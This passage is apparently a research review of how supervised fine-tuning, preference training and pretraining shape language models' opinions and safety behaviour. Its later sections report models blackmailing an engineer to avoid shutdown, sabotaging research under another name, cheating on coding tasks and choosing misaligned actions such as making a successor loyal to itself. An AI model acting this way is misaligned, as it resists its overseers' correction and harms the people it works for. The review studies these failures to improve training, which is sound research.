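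In these cases, reinforcement learning increased the number of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts, which sharpening alone would not do. But in every case, the model had already solved some problems of the same kind. Qu suggests that the studies disagree partly because their models started in different states. If a model already solves most problems occasionally, training mainly makes it more reliable. If it has the component skills and occasionally combines them, training can help it combine them on new problems. If it lacks a required skill, it may first need more SFT or midtraining. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that testing the component skills separately improves a forecast based on complete solutions.

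Earlier training may also affect the result of reinforcement learning. According to Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to sharpen a model, whereas reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints could also improve results at large $k$. Depending on its examples, an SFT stage may therefore supply a missing behaviour or narrow the range of behaviours available for reinforcement learning.

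### What changes with preference rewards

Most of these experiments used pass-or-fail rewards. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so a group of imperfect answers can still affect training. Suppose a fully frank answer to the café prompt starts with a probability of one in a million, but the model can reach it in six steps, each a little less flattering than the last. If each step has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has become normal, and brings a sixth of the total reward, plain gradient ascent takes about 480 units of time to reach the frank answer, compared with a million without the intermediate steps.

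Reinforcement learning can reach a new behaviour through intermediate steps only if the reward model scores each step higher than the one before. If the SFT model never showed a behaviour, judges probably never compared it with anything, so the reward model's score for it is extrapolated from other comparisons. This is seldom a serious obstacle to reducing common habits such as flattery, because most SFT models give frank answers often enough. It matters more when SFT has left a model that almost never presents one side of a question, which is one reason GRPO can fail to reverse one-sided opinions.

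DPO doesn't need to sample from the model it is training. Its data can contain answers written by people or other models, and its update doesn't depend on how often the current model would produce them. In the two-behaviour case, the initial slope on the log-odds is $\beta/2$ for any $p$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope for a one-in-a-million behaviour is 0.05, compared with a policy-gradient slope of 0.000001 for a reward lead of one point.

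But real prompts have more than two possible answers, and the pair that DPO compares can lose probability to the others. Suppose the SFT model's replies to the café prompt are kind and frank 20% of the time, curt and frank 20%, and flattering 60%. Judges compare only the two frank styles and prefer the kind one. Training could end with these probabilities:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
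| Kind and frank | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Curt and frank | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The preferred answer is now 15 times as probable as the rejected one, so the DPO loss has fallen, even though the preferred answer has become less common and flattery more common.

Razin and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They trace it to pairs whose two answers have similar representations inside the model, so that lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more probable. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%.

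## How far preference training changes values set by supervised fine-tuning

A model's opinions are a good test of how much preference training can change. Most models can argue for either side of a question, so if training fails to change an opinion, lack of ability is rarely the reason.

### Stances before and after preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked language models' opinions through post-training with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and climate action. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At intervals during training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The paper averages these estimates over each topic to get the model's stance, which it treats as the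 model's value. Two authors checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and found 92% agreement.

The experiments started from Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutrality on immigration by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neutrality came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, left the same model's neutrality almost unchanged and raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

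The stances in the two datasets explain the difference. About 72% of the WildChat examples on these topics were neutral, and in a sample of those neutral examples, 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples supported the topic. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions were an unplanned side effect.

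Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference policy and requires only a fixed margin between the better and the worse answer. They conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift".

The paper's own figures for UltraFeedback don't fully support its claim that preference training has a "minimal" effect on stances. On climate action, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, more than SFT on Alpaca did. Most of the other shifts were 0.13 or less, so preference training did usually change stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

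Neutrality fell for every topic and method in that comparison. One likely reason is that UltraFeedback rates answers partly for helpfulness, while many of the neutral answers the model had learned from WildChat were refusals. A preference for fuller answers could then make the model take sides more often, even if no judge compared two opinions.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the preference data. A typical pair might contain two balanced answers about immigration, one better organised than the other. A preference between them teaches the model something about organisation but almost nothing about which stance to take on immigration. They call the difference in stance between two answers the value gap. In both datasets, this gap was very small for most pairs, which differed mainly in length, tone or style.

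To test this explanation, they built a dataset with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two preference datasets and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer in favour and one against for each. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected.

The table shows the change in the probability of the rewarded stance, averaged over all 11 topics, for the two models trained with SFT on WildChat. The paper's appendix gives the results for each topic.

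| Model | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |

The same algorithm moved stances by about 0.1 on ordinary data and by 0.2 to 0.5 when the answers in each pair disagreed. With PPO, the change in data made little difference.

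### How far DPO reversed a stance

According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO amplifies a stance that the SFT model already leans towards but only partly reverses one that it leans against. On immigration, rewarding support raised Llama's support by 0.53, and rewarding opposition raised its opposition by 0.46. (The main text labels the second figure as a change in support, but the appendix shows that support fell by 0.06.)

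The appendix shows that the reversal isn't always partial. On abortion, rewarding opposition raised it by 0.90, close to the largest change possible. Averaged over all topics, Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support, while Qwen moved about half as far towards opposition as towards support. Of these two models, only Qwen shows the asymmetry.

The WildChat models often started out neutral, so many of these changes also weren't strictly reversals. On abortion, nearly all the new opposition replaced neutral answers, and support fell by only 0.05. Climate action is a better test of reversal, because Llama's support fell by 0.40 there while its opposition rose by 0.57.

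Simple arithmetic can produce the asymmetry where it does occur. Suppose DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by 20, whichever stance that is. A stance that starts at 40% rises to 93%, but one that starts at 2% rises only to 29%, so it still isn't the usual answer.

Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute the asymmetry to DPO's reference policy, which they argue keeps the model near its SFT starting point. That can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO has no reference policy and had an even stronger asymmetry. They also write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps DPO closer to the reference. The standard reading is the opposite, because a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer at the optimum. A short run could still produce the pattern they describe, since a larger $\beta$ makes DPO's first updates larger.

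### Why PPO hardly moved

The paper points to the KL penalty to explain why PPO shifted values so little, and weaker penalties did allow somewhat larger shifts. But with the coefficient of 0.05 used in the main runs, a one-point difference in reward between two stances would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring stance by $e^{20}$ at the optimum. So the penalty alone would hardly have preserved the model's original stance unless the reward model scored the two almost equally.

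The difference between the algorithms may have other causes. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of the difference may come from the size of the updates. PPO also learns only from answers the model writes during training, and a model that has learned to decline such questions may rarely write an answer against immigration.

In the models trained on Alpaca, PPO produced large changes. When Bhatia and colleagues rewarded opposition, PPO raised it by an average of 0.36 over the 11 topics, compared with 0.27 for DPO. On gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, PPO lowered support by 0.53. These models took sides more readily, which may have given PPO more opposing answers to reward. However, the appendix lists shifts for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after Alpaca that are identical to two decimal places. At least one of the two sets is probably a copying error, so the result needs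 checking before anyone relies on it. If even one set is right, PPO doesn't generally preserve the values learned in SFT.

### Finding value gaps in public data

Ordinary preference data contains some pairs whose answers clearly differ in values, and DPO can learn from those pairs once someone has picked them out. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to a particular value. They took the values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Of the 66 values, 49 had enough material for 4,000 pairs each, and they dropped the other 17 because public data contained too little about them.

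Before this preference training, they ran SFT on four base models with about 20,000 examples, after removing any that related to the chosen values. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each value, and tested the copies in scenarios where two values called for different actions. Training on a value consistently made the models favour it. This shows that DPO can instil a value in a model that SFT has left fairly neutral, but they didn't test whether DPO can reverse a value that SFT has taught.

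### Trying to undo one-sided fine-tuning

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a team led from Kyoto University, ran that test in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They gave models a political leaning through SFT and then tried to remove it. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, keeping only those on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They reworded 100 of these questions 25 times each to make 2,500 training examples. They prepared 11 versions of the data, with the share of Democratic answers ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They also ran experiments that divided people by education and by religion.

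The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the Democratic majority, out of those on which it matches either party's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers match each party's majority equally often.

SFT exaggerated the imbalance in its data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.72 after training on 60% Democratic answers and 0.26 after training on 40%. Part of this exaggeration comes from the score, which is based only on the most probable answer. A model that reproduced the 60% mixture exactly would give every Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 and so score 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, the exaggeration shrank, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear.

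They then took 11 SFT versions of each model, with leanings from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and trained each one further on every mixture. The table shows how many of the 11 never reached an even score with any final-stage mixture. In the three-stage paths, the middle stage repeated the original mixture, which reinforced the leaning before they tried to remove it in the last stage.

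| Training after the first SFT stage | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

In a second round of SFT, a mixture between 40% and 60% was enough to balance every model, however strongly it leaned. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started.

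The most one-sided Llama models show how much opposing data each method needs for a reversal. In the next table, a reversal means that the score crossed to the other party's side and ended above 0.6 or below 0.4.

| Final stage | Opposing answers needed, Republican start | Opposing answers needed, Democratic start |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | 60% |
| DPO | 80% | 70% |
| GRPO | No reversal even at 100% | No reversal even at 100% |

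GRPO brought the Democratic model to rough balance once at least 80% of the target answers were Republican, but the Republican model stayed Republican at every mixture.

### What each method does with balanced data

The three objectives treat a mixture of opinions differently. Let $m$ be the share of opposing answers in the new data and $q$ the probability that the model gives the opposing answer. The SFT loss is lowest at $q = m$ whatever the initial value of $q$, so training on evenly split data moves $q$ towards 0.5.

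DPO's loss depends on change from the starting policy. If a share $m$ of the judgements prefers the opposing answer, the loss is lowest when

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

where $q_0$ is the opposing answer's starting probability. With $m = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the last term is zero, and the best policy is the one the model already has. Balanced judgements tell DPO that neither answer deserves to gain on the other.

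The equation also gives the share of opposing data needed to bring a model to an even split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in these runs, a model that starts by giving the opposing answer a probability of 1% needs 61% opposing judgements, and one that starts at 1 in 22,000 needs 73%. These shares are consistent with the thresholds Liu and colleagues observed, although real runs may not reach the optimum.

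For GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the program drew one party's answer as the target for all eight, choosing the opposing party's with probability $m$. A matching answer scored between 0.7 and 1, and any other answer scored 0. Treating a match as worth one point, and ignoring the scaling that GRPO applies within each group, the slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of the opposing answer is

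$$q(1-q)(2m-1)$$

When the targets are balanced, the slope is zero for any $q$ because both answers earn the same reward on average. GRPO therefore doesn't push the model towards an even split. When most targets are opposing, GRPO pushes the model towards the opposing answer, but the slope is almost zero if the model rarely gives that answer.

In that case, most groups contain eight copies of the same option, which all get the same score and so leave the weights unchanged. If the opposing answer has a probability of 1%, about 8% of groups will include it. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% will. Raising the share of opposing targets to 100% doesn't help if the model never writes an answer that matches them.

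Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO may have changed opinions less because the models' sampled answers were identical, and their measurements of confidence are consistent with this. After SFT on only one party's answers, the models assigned nearly all their probability to a single option. DPO also made models more confident, which may be why adding GRPO after DPO removed so few leanings. The KL penalty did not contribute, since Liu and colleagues had set its coefficient to zero.

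SFT ran at 40 times the learning rate of DPO and GRPO, so some of its advantage may come from larger updates. This doesn't affect the explanation for balanced data, where nothing would push the model back toward balance under DPO or GRPO at any learning rate.

### How well a reversal lasts

Two models with the same opinions can differ in how easily those opinions change. Liu and colleagues applied five interventions to Llama models and measured the flip rate, the share of answers matching the model's preferred party that switched to the other party's answer.

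Two of the interventions altered the weights. One halved the change made by the last training stage, and the other fine-tuned the model on 40 opposing answers to questions outside the test set. The table gives flip rates for models trained in two stages, starting with SFT.

| Leaning after each stage | Last stage | Flips after halving the last change | Flips after 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
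| Republican, then Democratic | SFT | 38% | 21% |
| Republican, then Democratic | DPO | 94% | 63% |
| Democratic, then Republican | SFT | 39% | 24% |
| Democratic, then Republican | DPO | 59% | 48% |
| Democratic both times | SFT | 2% | 12% |
| Democratic both times | DPO | 1% | 34% |
| Republican both times | SFT | 0% | 19% |
| Republican both times | DPO | 0% | 24% |

Models that held the final opinion all along serve as a control for the relapse test. When SFT had reversed a model's leaning, 40 examples flipped only a few more answers than in these controls. The same examples flipped far more answers after a reversal by DPO, up to 63% compared with 34% in the controls. The old leaning was still easy to bring back after DPO, so by this test DPO had changed the leaning but not overridden it.

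The results of halving the last change are harder to interpret because SFT's higher learning rate probably produced a larger change to the weights, and half of a larger change could still be enough to sustain the new opinion.

Prompts had a different effect. Liu and colleagues told the models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models that were Democratic after two stages of training, this flipped 39% of answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, 14% if it had made the model Democratic and 2% if it had made the model Republican. An opinion that resists a prompt to reverse it may therefore still change after a little more training.

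### Gemini with and without the later stages

Most of these experiments used small models and deliberately simple data. In an informal research update published in 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar comparison at the scale of commercial models. The team applied only the SFT stage of the Gemini recipe to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

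The team compared how often the SFT-only and production models chose the wrong action in written dilemmas and how often they showed signs of knowing they were being tested. It also measured unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and cheating on a task that asked the model to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script it couldn't edit. Automated raters then assessed the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two models were "remarkably similar" across these evaluations. The team had not expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

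The team warns against extending the claim to other model families and says it may not hold for future Gemini versions. Many of the behaviours the automated raters flagged in user prompts were probably false positives, which would make two models look more alike than they are. Similar totals can also hide changes in opposite directions on different prompts. The comparison also doesn't show how strongly the later training targeted these behaviours. If few of its rewards distinguished safe choices from unsafe ones, it would have left the behaviours unchanged for the same reason that training on UltraFeedback leaves opinions mostly unchanged.

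### Reinforcement learning inside the SFT data

An SFT-only model may also reflect earlier reinforcement learning, if the models that wrote its example answers were trained with it. The update doesn't identify who or what wrote the answers in the Gemini mixture. If earlier production versions of Gemini wrote many of them, SFT would have copied the effects of those versions' reinforcement learning, and the comparison would show only that another round of reinforcement learning adds little.

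A follow-up from Google DeepMind makes this more plausible but doesn't settle it. The team had noticed that removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove the behaviour. To learn why, they studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini that other models lacked: it expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

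To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo 3's original answers, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from the recent models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

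The model blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely did neither when trained on the other answers to the same prompts. Both traits therefore came mainly from the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

The answers to some small groups of prompts had a large effect. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts about the date, while using Olmo's for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed them. But deleting the 734 prompts from the Gemini set had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts in which an answer involved role-play.

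Deleting an example removes one source of a behaviour but adds no evidence against it, and the model may still learn it from the remaining answers. Replacing the answer gives the model a different behaviour to learn. The team doesn't know exactly how the remaining answers pass on the trait. They may contain mild versions of it that a filter misses, or the model may generalise from them to the sort of assistant that would write them.

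Liu and colleagues found that opinions can spread between models through even less related data. They had Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions each from tests of general knowledge, commonsense reasoning and mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every model family and with every test, the small models on average leaned the same way as their teachers, although the training data contained no opinion questions.

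The teacher in the follow-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a production model, so the follow-up shows that SFT can pass on traits from a teacher that has been through reinforcement learning. It doesn't show which of the teacher's training stages produced those traits. The team says a behaviour becomes easier to transfer once a teacher has it, and names reinforcement learning as one way to give it to the teacher.

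### When preference training reverses a value

Preference training can reverse a value taught by SFT if the preferred and rejected answers differ on that value and enough judgements favour the new side. With DPO, the share required depends on how strong the old value is. An even split leaves the old value in place, and reversing it in the most one-sided models in the Kyoto experiments took 70% to 80% of judgements against it. Developers can't produce a balanced model by training it with DPO on balanced comparisons, but a second round of SFT on balanced answers worked every time.

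Methods that learn from the model's own answers also require that the model still give the opposing answer often enough for the reward to reinforce it. A short round of SFT on opposing examples could restore those answers first, much as brief SFT gave small models enough successes on combined tasks for reinforcement learning to work. None of these studies tested this on opinions.

The size of the updates may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In both sets of controlled experiments, the most effective method used a learning rate 20 to 40 times that of at least one other method, so neither set shows how PPO or GRPO would perform with larger updates.

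Because the value gap in public data is low, there are two possible explanations when a finished model's opinions match those of its SFT version. Preference training may have been unable to change them, or the preference data may never have favoured different ones. The experiments with opposed answers support the second explanation for DPO. Testing which explanation applies to Gemini would require training the SFT-only model on rewards that directly oppose one of the traits.

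## How far pretraining still shapes a model after post-training

The Gemini comparison grouped pretraining and SFT together, so it can't show how much the base model contributes on its own. Measuring that requires base models that differ in one known way and then receive identical post-training.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, using about 20,000 GPU-hours per model. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed in the amount and kind of text about AI in their data. The web contains many stories and research papers in which an AI deceives its developers or resists being shut down. A model trained to predict such text may also give that behaviour a high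 probability when it writes as an AI assistant.

The first model was pretrained on unfiltered data. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to flag about 9% of the pretraining data, mostly text about AI, and replaced it with other text. The third and fourth were pretrained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes a misaligned action, meaning one that goes against what its developers or users want, in the third model's documents and an aligned action in the fourth's.

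The test consists of 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the designing AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions were based on textbook chapters and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

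| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples helped far more than removing text about AI, and the benefit extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The misaligned examples had a smaller effect, which did not extend to those situations.

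All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. The researchers tested them with a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model with added aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

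This 25-point difference persisted through post-training, which wasn't aimed at removing it. The safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test covers behaviors such as deception and power-seeking. DPO only adjusts the odds a model starts with, so preference judgements that have no bearing on a choice don't change its odds. Tice and colleagues attribute a slight rise in the aligned-text model's misaligned choices during post-training to the same mismatch between training and test. The experiment therefore shows that differences from pretraining can outlast ordinary post-training, but not whether they would outlast preference training on these very choices.

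A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do over a long task with tools, and models this small can't manage such tasks. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and each condition had only one training run.

The aligned documents also worked when added late in training. In a further comparison, when they were added throughout pretraining and midtraining, the model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. When a tenth as many were added in a short extra phase that made up the last 1% of base-model training, the rate was 15.2%. A developer with an existing base model could therefore get most of the benefit with little extra training, though average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

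### The model with extra bad examples

Before post-training, the model with added misaligned examples chose misaligned actions most often, at 51%, but after post-training it chose them less often than the unfiltered model did. Based on earlier work on undesirable training data, Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to a bad behaviour early in training makes it easier for post-training to target. If the network represents the behaviour separately from everything else, post-training can suppress it without changing much else.

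Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, show how such a separation can arise in very small transformers. Their models had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, inferring which from examples in the prompt. Some models trained on an even mixture of the two tasks throughout. Others started with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even mixture. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task. The models trained on an even mixture throughout also began refusing the other task, at least early in fine-tuning, while the others seldom did.

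The networks' internals were consistent with this. In models that had learned one task before the other, disabling the second layer's attention block cut accuracy on copy-first to 2% and left copy-last at 99%. In models trained on an even mixture, disabling it cut accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In these models, both tasks relied on the same parts of the network, so a refusal attached to one task also affected the other.

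A second experiment is closer to the case of misaligned text. The models learned to write short profiles of people, subject to rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". For one group, the share of training profiles that broke a rule rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining, and for the other it stayed at 40%. Fine-tuning on rule-abiding profiles then brought violations in freely generated text close to zero in both groups. But when a prompt mentioned Bob and stopped just before his job, the models trained on the constant 40% share still gave wrong answers more probability than the other group did. Counting violations in freely generated text would have missed this.

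This makes the suggested explanation more plausible, but it is a poor match for the result that needs explaining. Bruijns and colleagues changed the order of the data and kept the amount of bad data about the same, whereas the *Alignment Pretraining* models differed in how much bad data they were trained on. The evidence on timing may even count against the explanation. In the profile experiment, bad data that came mostly late made the later fine-tuning work better, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, misaligned documents added only near the end of base-model training produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices. With a single run per condition, chance is also a possible explanation.

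### Blackmail and the gaps in safety training

Anthropic came to a similar view of pretraining after a failure in its own models. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies acted as email agents in fictional firms where an engineer planned to shut them down. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to reveal the engineer's affair unless he called off the shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations. Rewards in Claude's behavioural training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Claude might have generalised badly from other training, such as capabilities training. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story.

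They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. A test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research supports this explanation, because the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model to behave well as Claude more than as an AI system in general. Accounts of models as collections of personas develop this idea further.

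If the pretraining prior causes misaligned behaviour, changing the prior should reduce that behaviour even when the chat training stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues continued next-token training of a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, then applied SFT on a generic set of chats. Misaligned behaviour fell significantly, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

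Even if blackmail did come from pretraining, a modest amount of well-chosen SFT was enough to make it rare. Training on ten thousand example transcripts in which an AI resists a similar temptation reduced average misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate dropped to about 3%. The most efficient data didn't involve agents at all. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the test.

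To test whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic SFT. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution and then given different kinds of SFT. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmless behaviour. The versions that did better before reinforcement learning still did better after it, and the team reports that training on the documents and reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

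This is good evidence that a better prior is compatible with reinforcement learning, but only a mild test of whether that prior lasts, because the rewards favoured the same sort of conduct as the documents. The diagnosis is also less secure than the post suggests. The team argues that training rewards can't have caused the blackmail, since behaviour improved during reinforcement learning even in the version without the documents. That counts against the first explanation, but a run made up of harmlessness environments can't test the second, which is that training for other purposes caused the blackmail.

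### A stress test with two motives

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training is less helpful. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares out work by rules that don't mention price, or pick the cheapest crew. They midtrained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, some on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control group on unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and profit pointed to the same crew, and finally tested them on cases where the two pointed to different crews.

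In a second condition, 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed the clerk choosing profit over the charter. In a third, 2% showed the clerk choosing the charter over profit. The table gives the share of test decisions in which GLM-4.5-Air models with 190 million tokens of midtraining followed the charter.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
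| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples were ambiguous, midtraining determined which motive the model followed. But when 2% of the examples favoured profit, the charter documents made a difference of only eight points over the control. Increasing the documents from 190 million to a billion tokens raised the charter rate from 13% to 17%.

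Only the 164 conflicting examples gave the model evidence about which motive to prefer, because the other 98% fit both equally well. The result is therefore less surprising than the 2% figure makes it sound. Suppose midtraining leaves odds of nine to one in favour of the charter, and each conflicting example fits the profit motive twice as well as the charter. Four such examples are then enough to make the profit motive more likely. Network training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the arithmetic shows why a strong prior may give little protection against a small amount of direct evidence.

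The last column of the table shows a more durable effect of the documents, which still influenced the model's choices but no longer determined them. With 2% of examples favouring the charter, the control model followed it 77% of the time and the profit-midtrained model only 38%. Baines and colleagues write that the conflicting examples reverse the preference in both directions, but the profit-midtrained model still chose profit somewhat more often than the charter, 46% to 38%.

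The charter-midtrained model with ambiguous examples and the one with 2% profit examples knew the charter about equally well and endorsed following rules over profit about equally often. They differed when they had to assign crews, so talking to the models would not have revealed the change.

Midtraining also had less effect than its proponents hope on behaviour that fine-tuning never demonstrates. The fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, fine-tuning on code that used four of the language's rules made the models less likely to use four others they had learned from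 documents. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%.

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on documents that explain its developer's specification before fine-tuning it on examples of the specified behaviour. In the paper's best-known result, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct misbehaved in 68% of trials on the same kind of test as Claude's blackmail scenario. Fine-tuning on good examples reduced this to 48%, and midtraining followed by the same fine-tuning reduced it to 5%. The reproduction closely matched all three figures.

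It also found the method more fragile than the original did. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining and from 44% to 65% without it. At 20% contradictory examples, the midtrained model's rate was 67%, about where the untreated model had started. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contradictory. Midtraining softened the effect of bad examples in both models, but by very different amounts.

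A second part of *Model Spec Midtraining* tests whether documents can change what a model learns from the same examples. The examples express a liking for cream cheese, and the documents tie that liking either to affordability or to love of America. If the method works, fine-tuning on the examples should make a model favour affordable things after training on the affordability documents, and American things after training on the America documents. Baines and colleagues measured whether documents and examples together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two values, the combined effect was larger in seven of the twelve comparisons, though only marginally in one of them.

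### After reasoning training

The strongest published evidence that midtraining effects can fade comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026. The team used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

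On the two-option questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models still ranked in the expected order after reasoning training, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less like the documents. On most tests in ordinary chat, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The exception was blackmail, where aligned documents led to better behaviour. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the three were indistinguishable on average.

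After reasoning training, a difference remained on questions close to the documents but mostly did not appear on others, so the common summary that reasoning training wipes out the effect is too strong. Since the misaligned documents often helped as much as the aligned ones, OpenAI suggests that both may make the subject of alignment more salient to the model, so that it later learns good conduct more easily. That would also fit the good result of the misaligned-text model in *Alignment Pretraining*, and it would mean that the models had learned what the documents were about more than whether they were aligned or misaligned.

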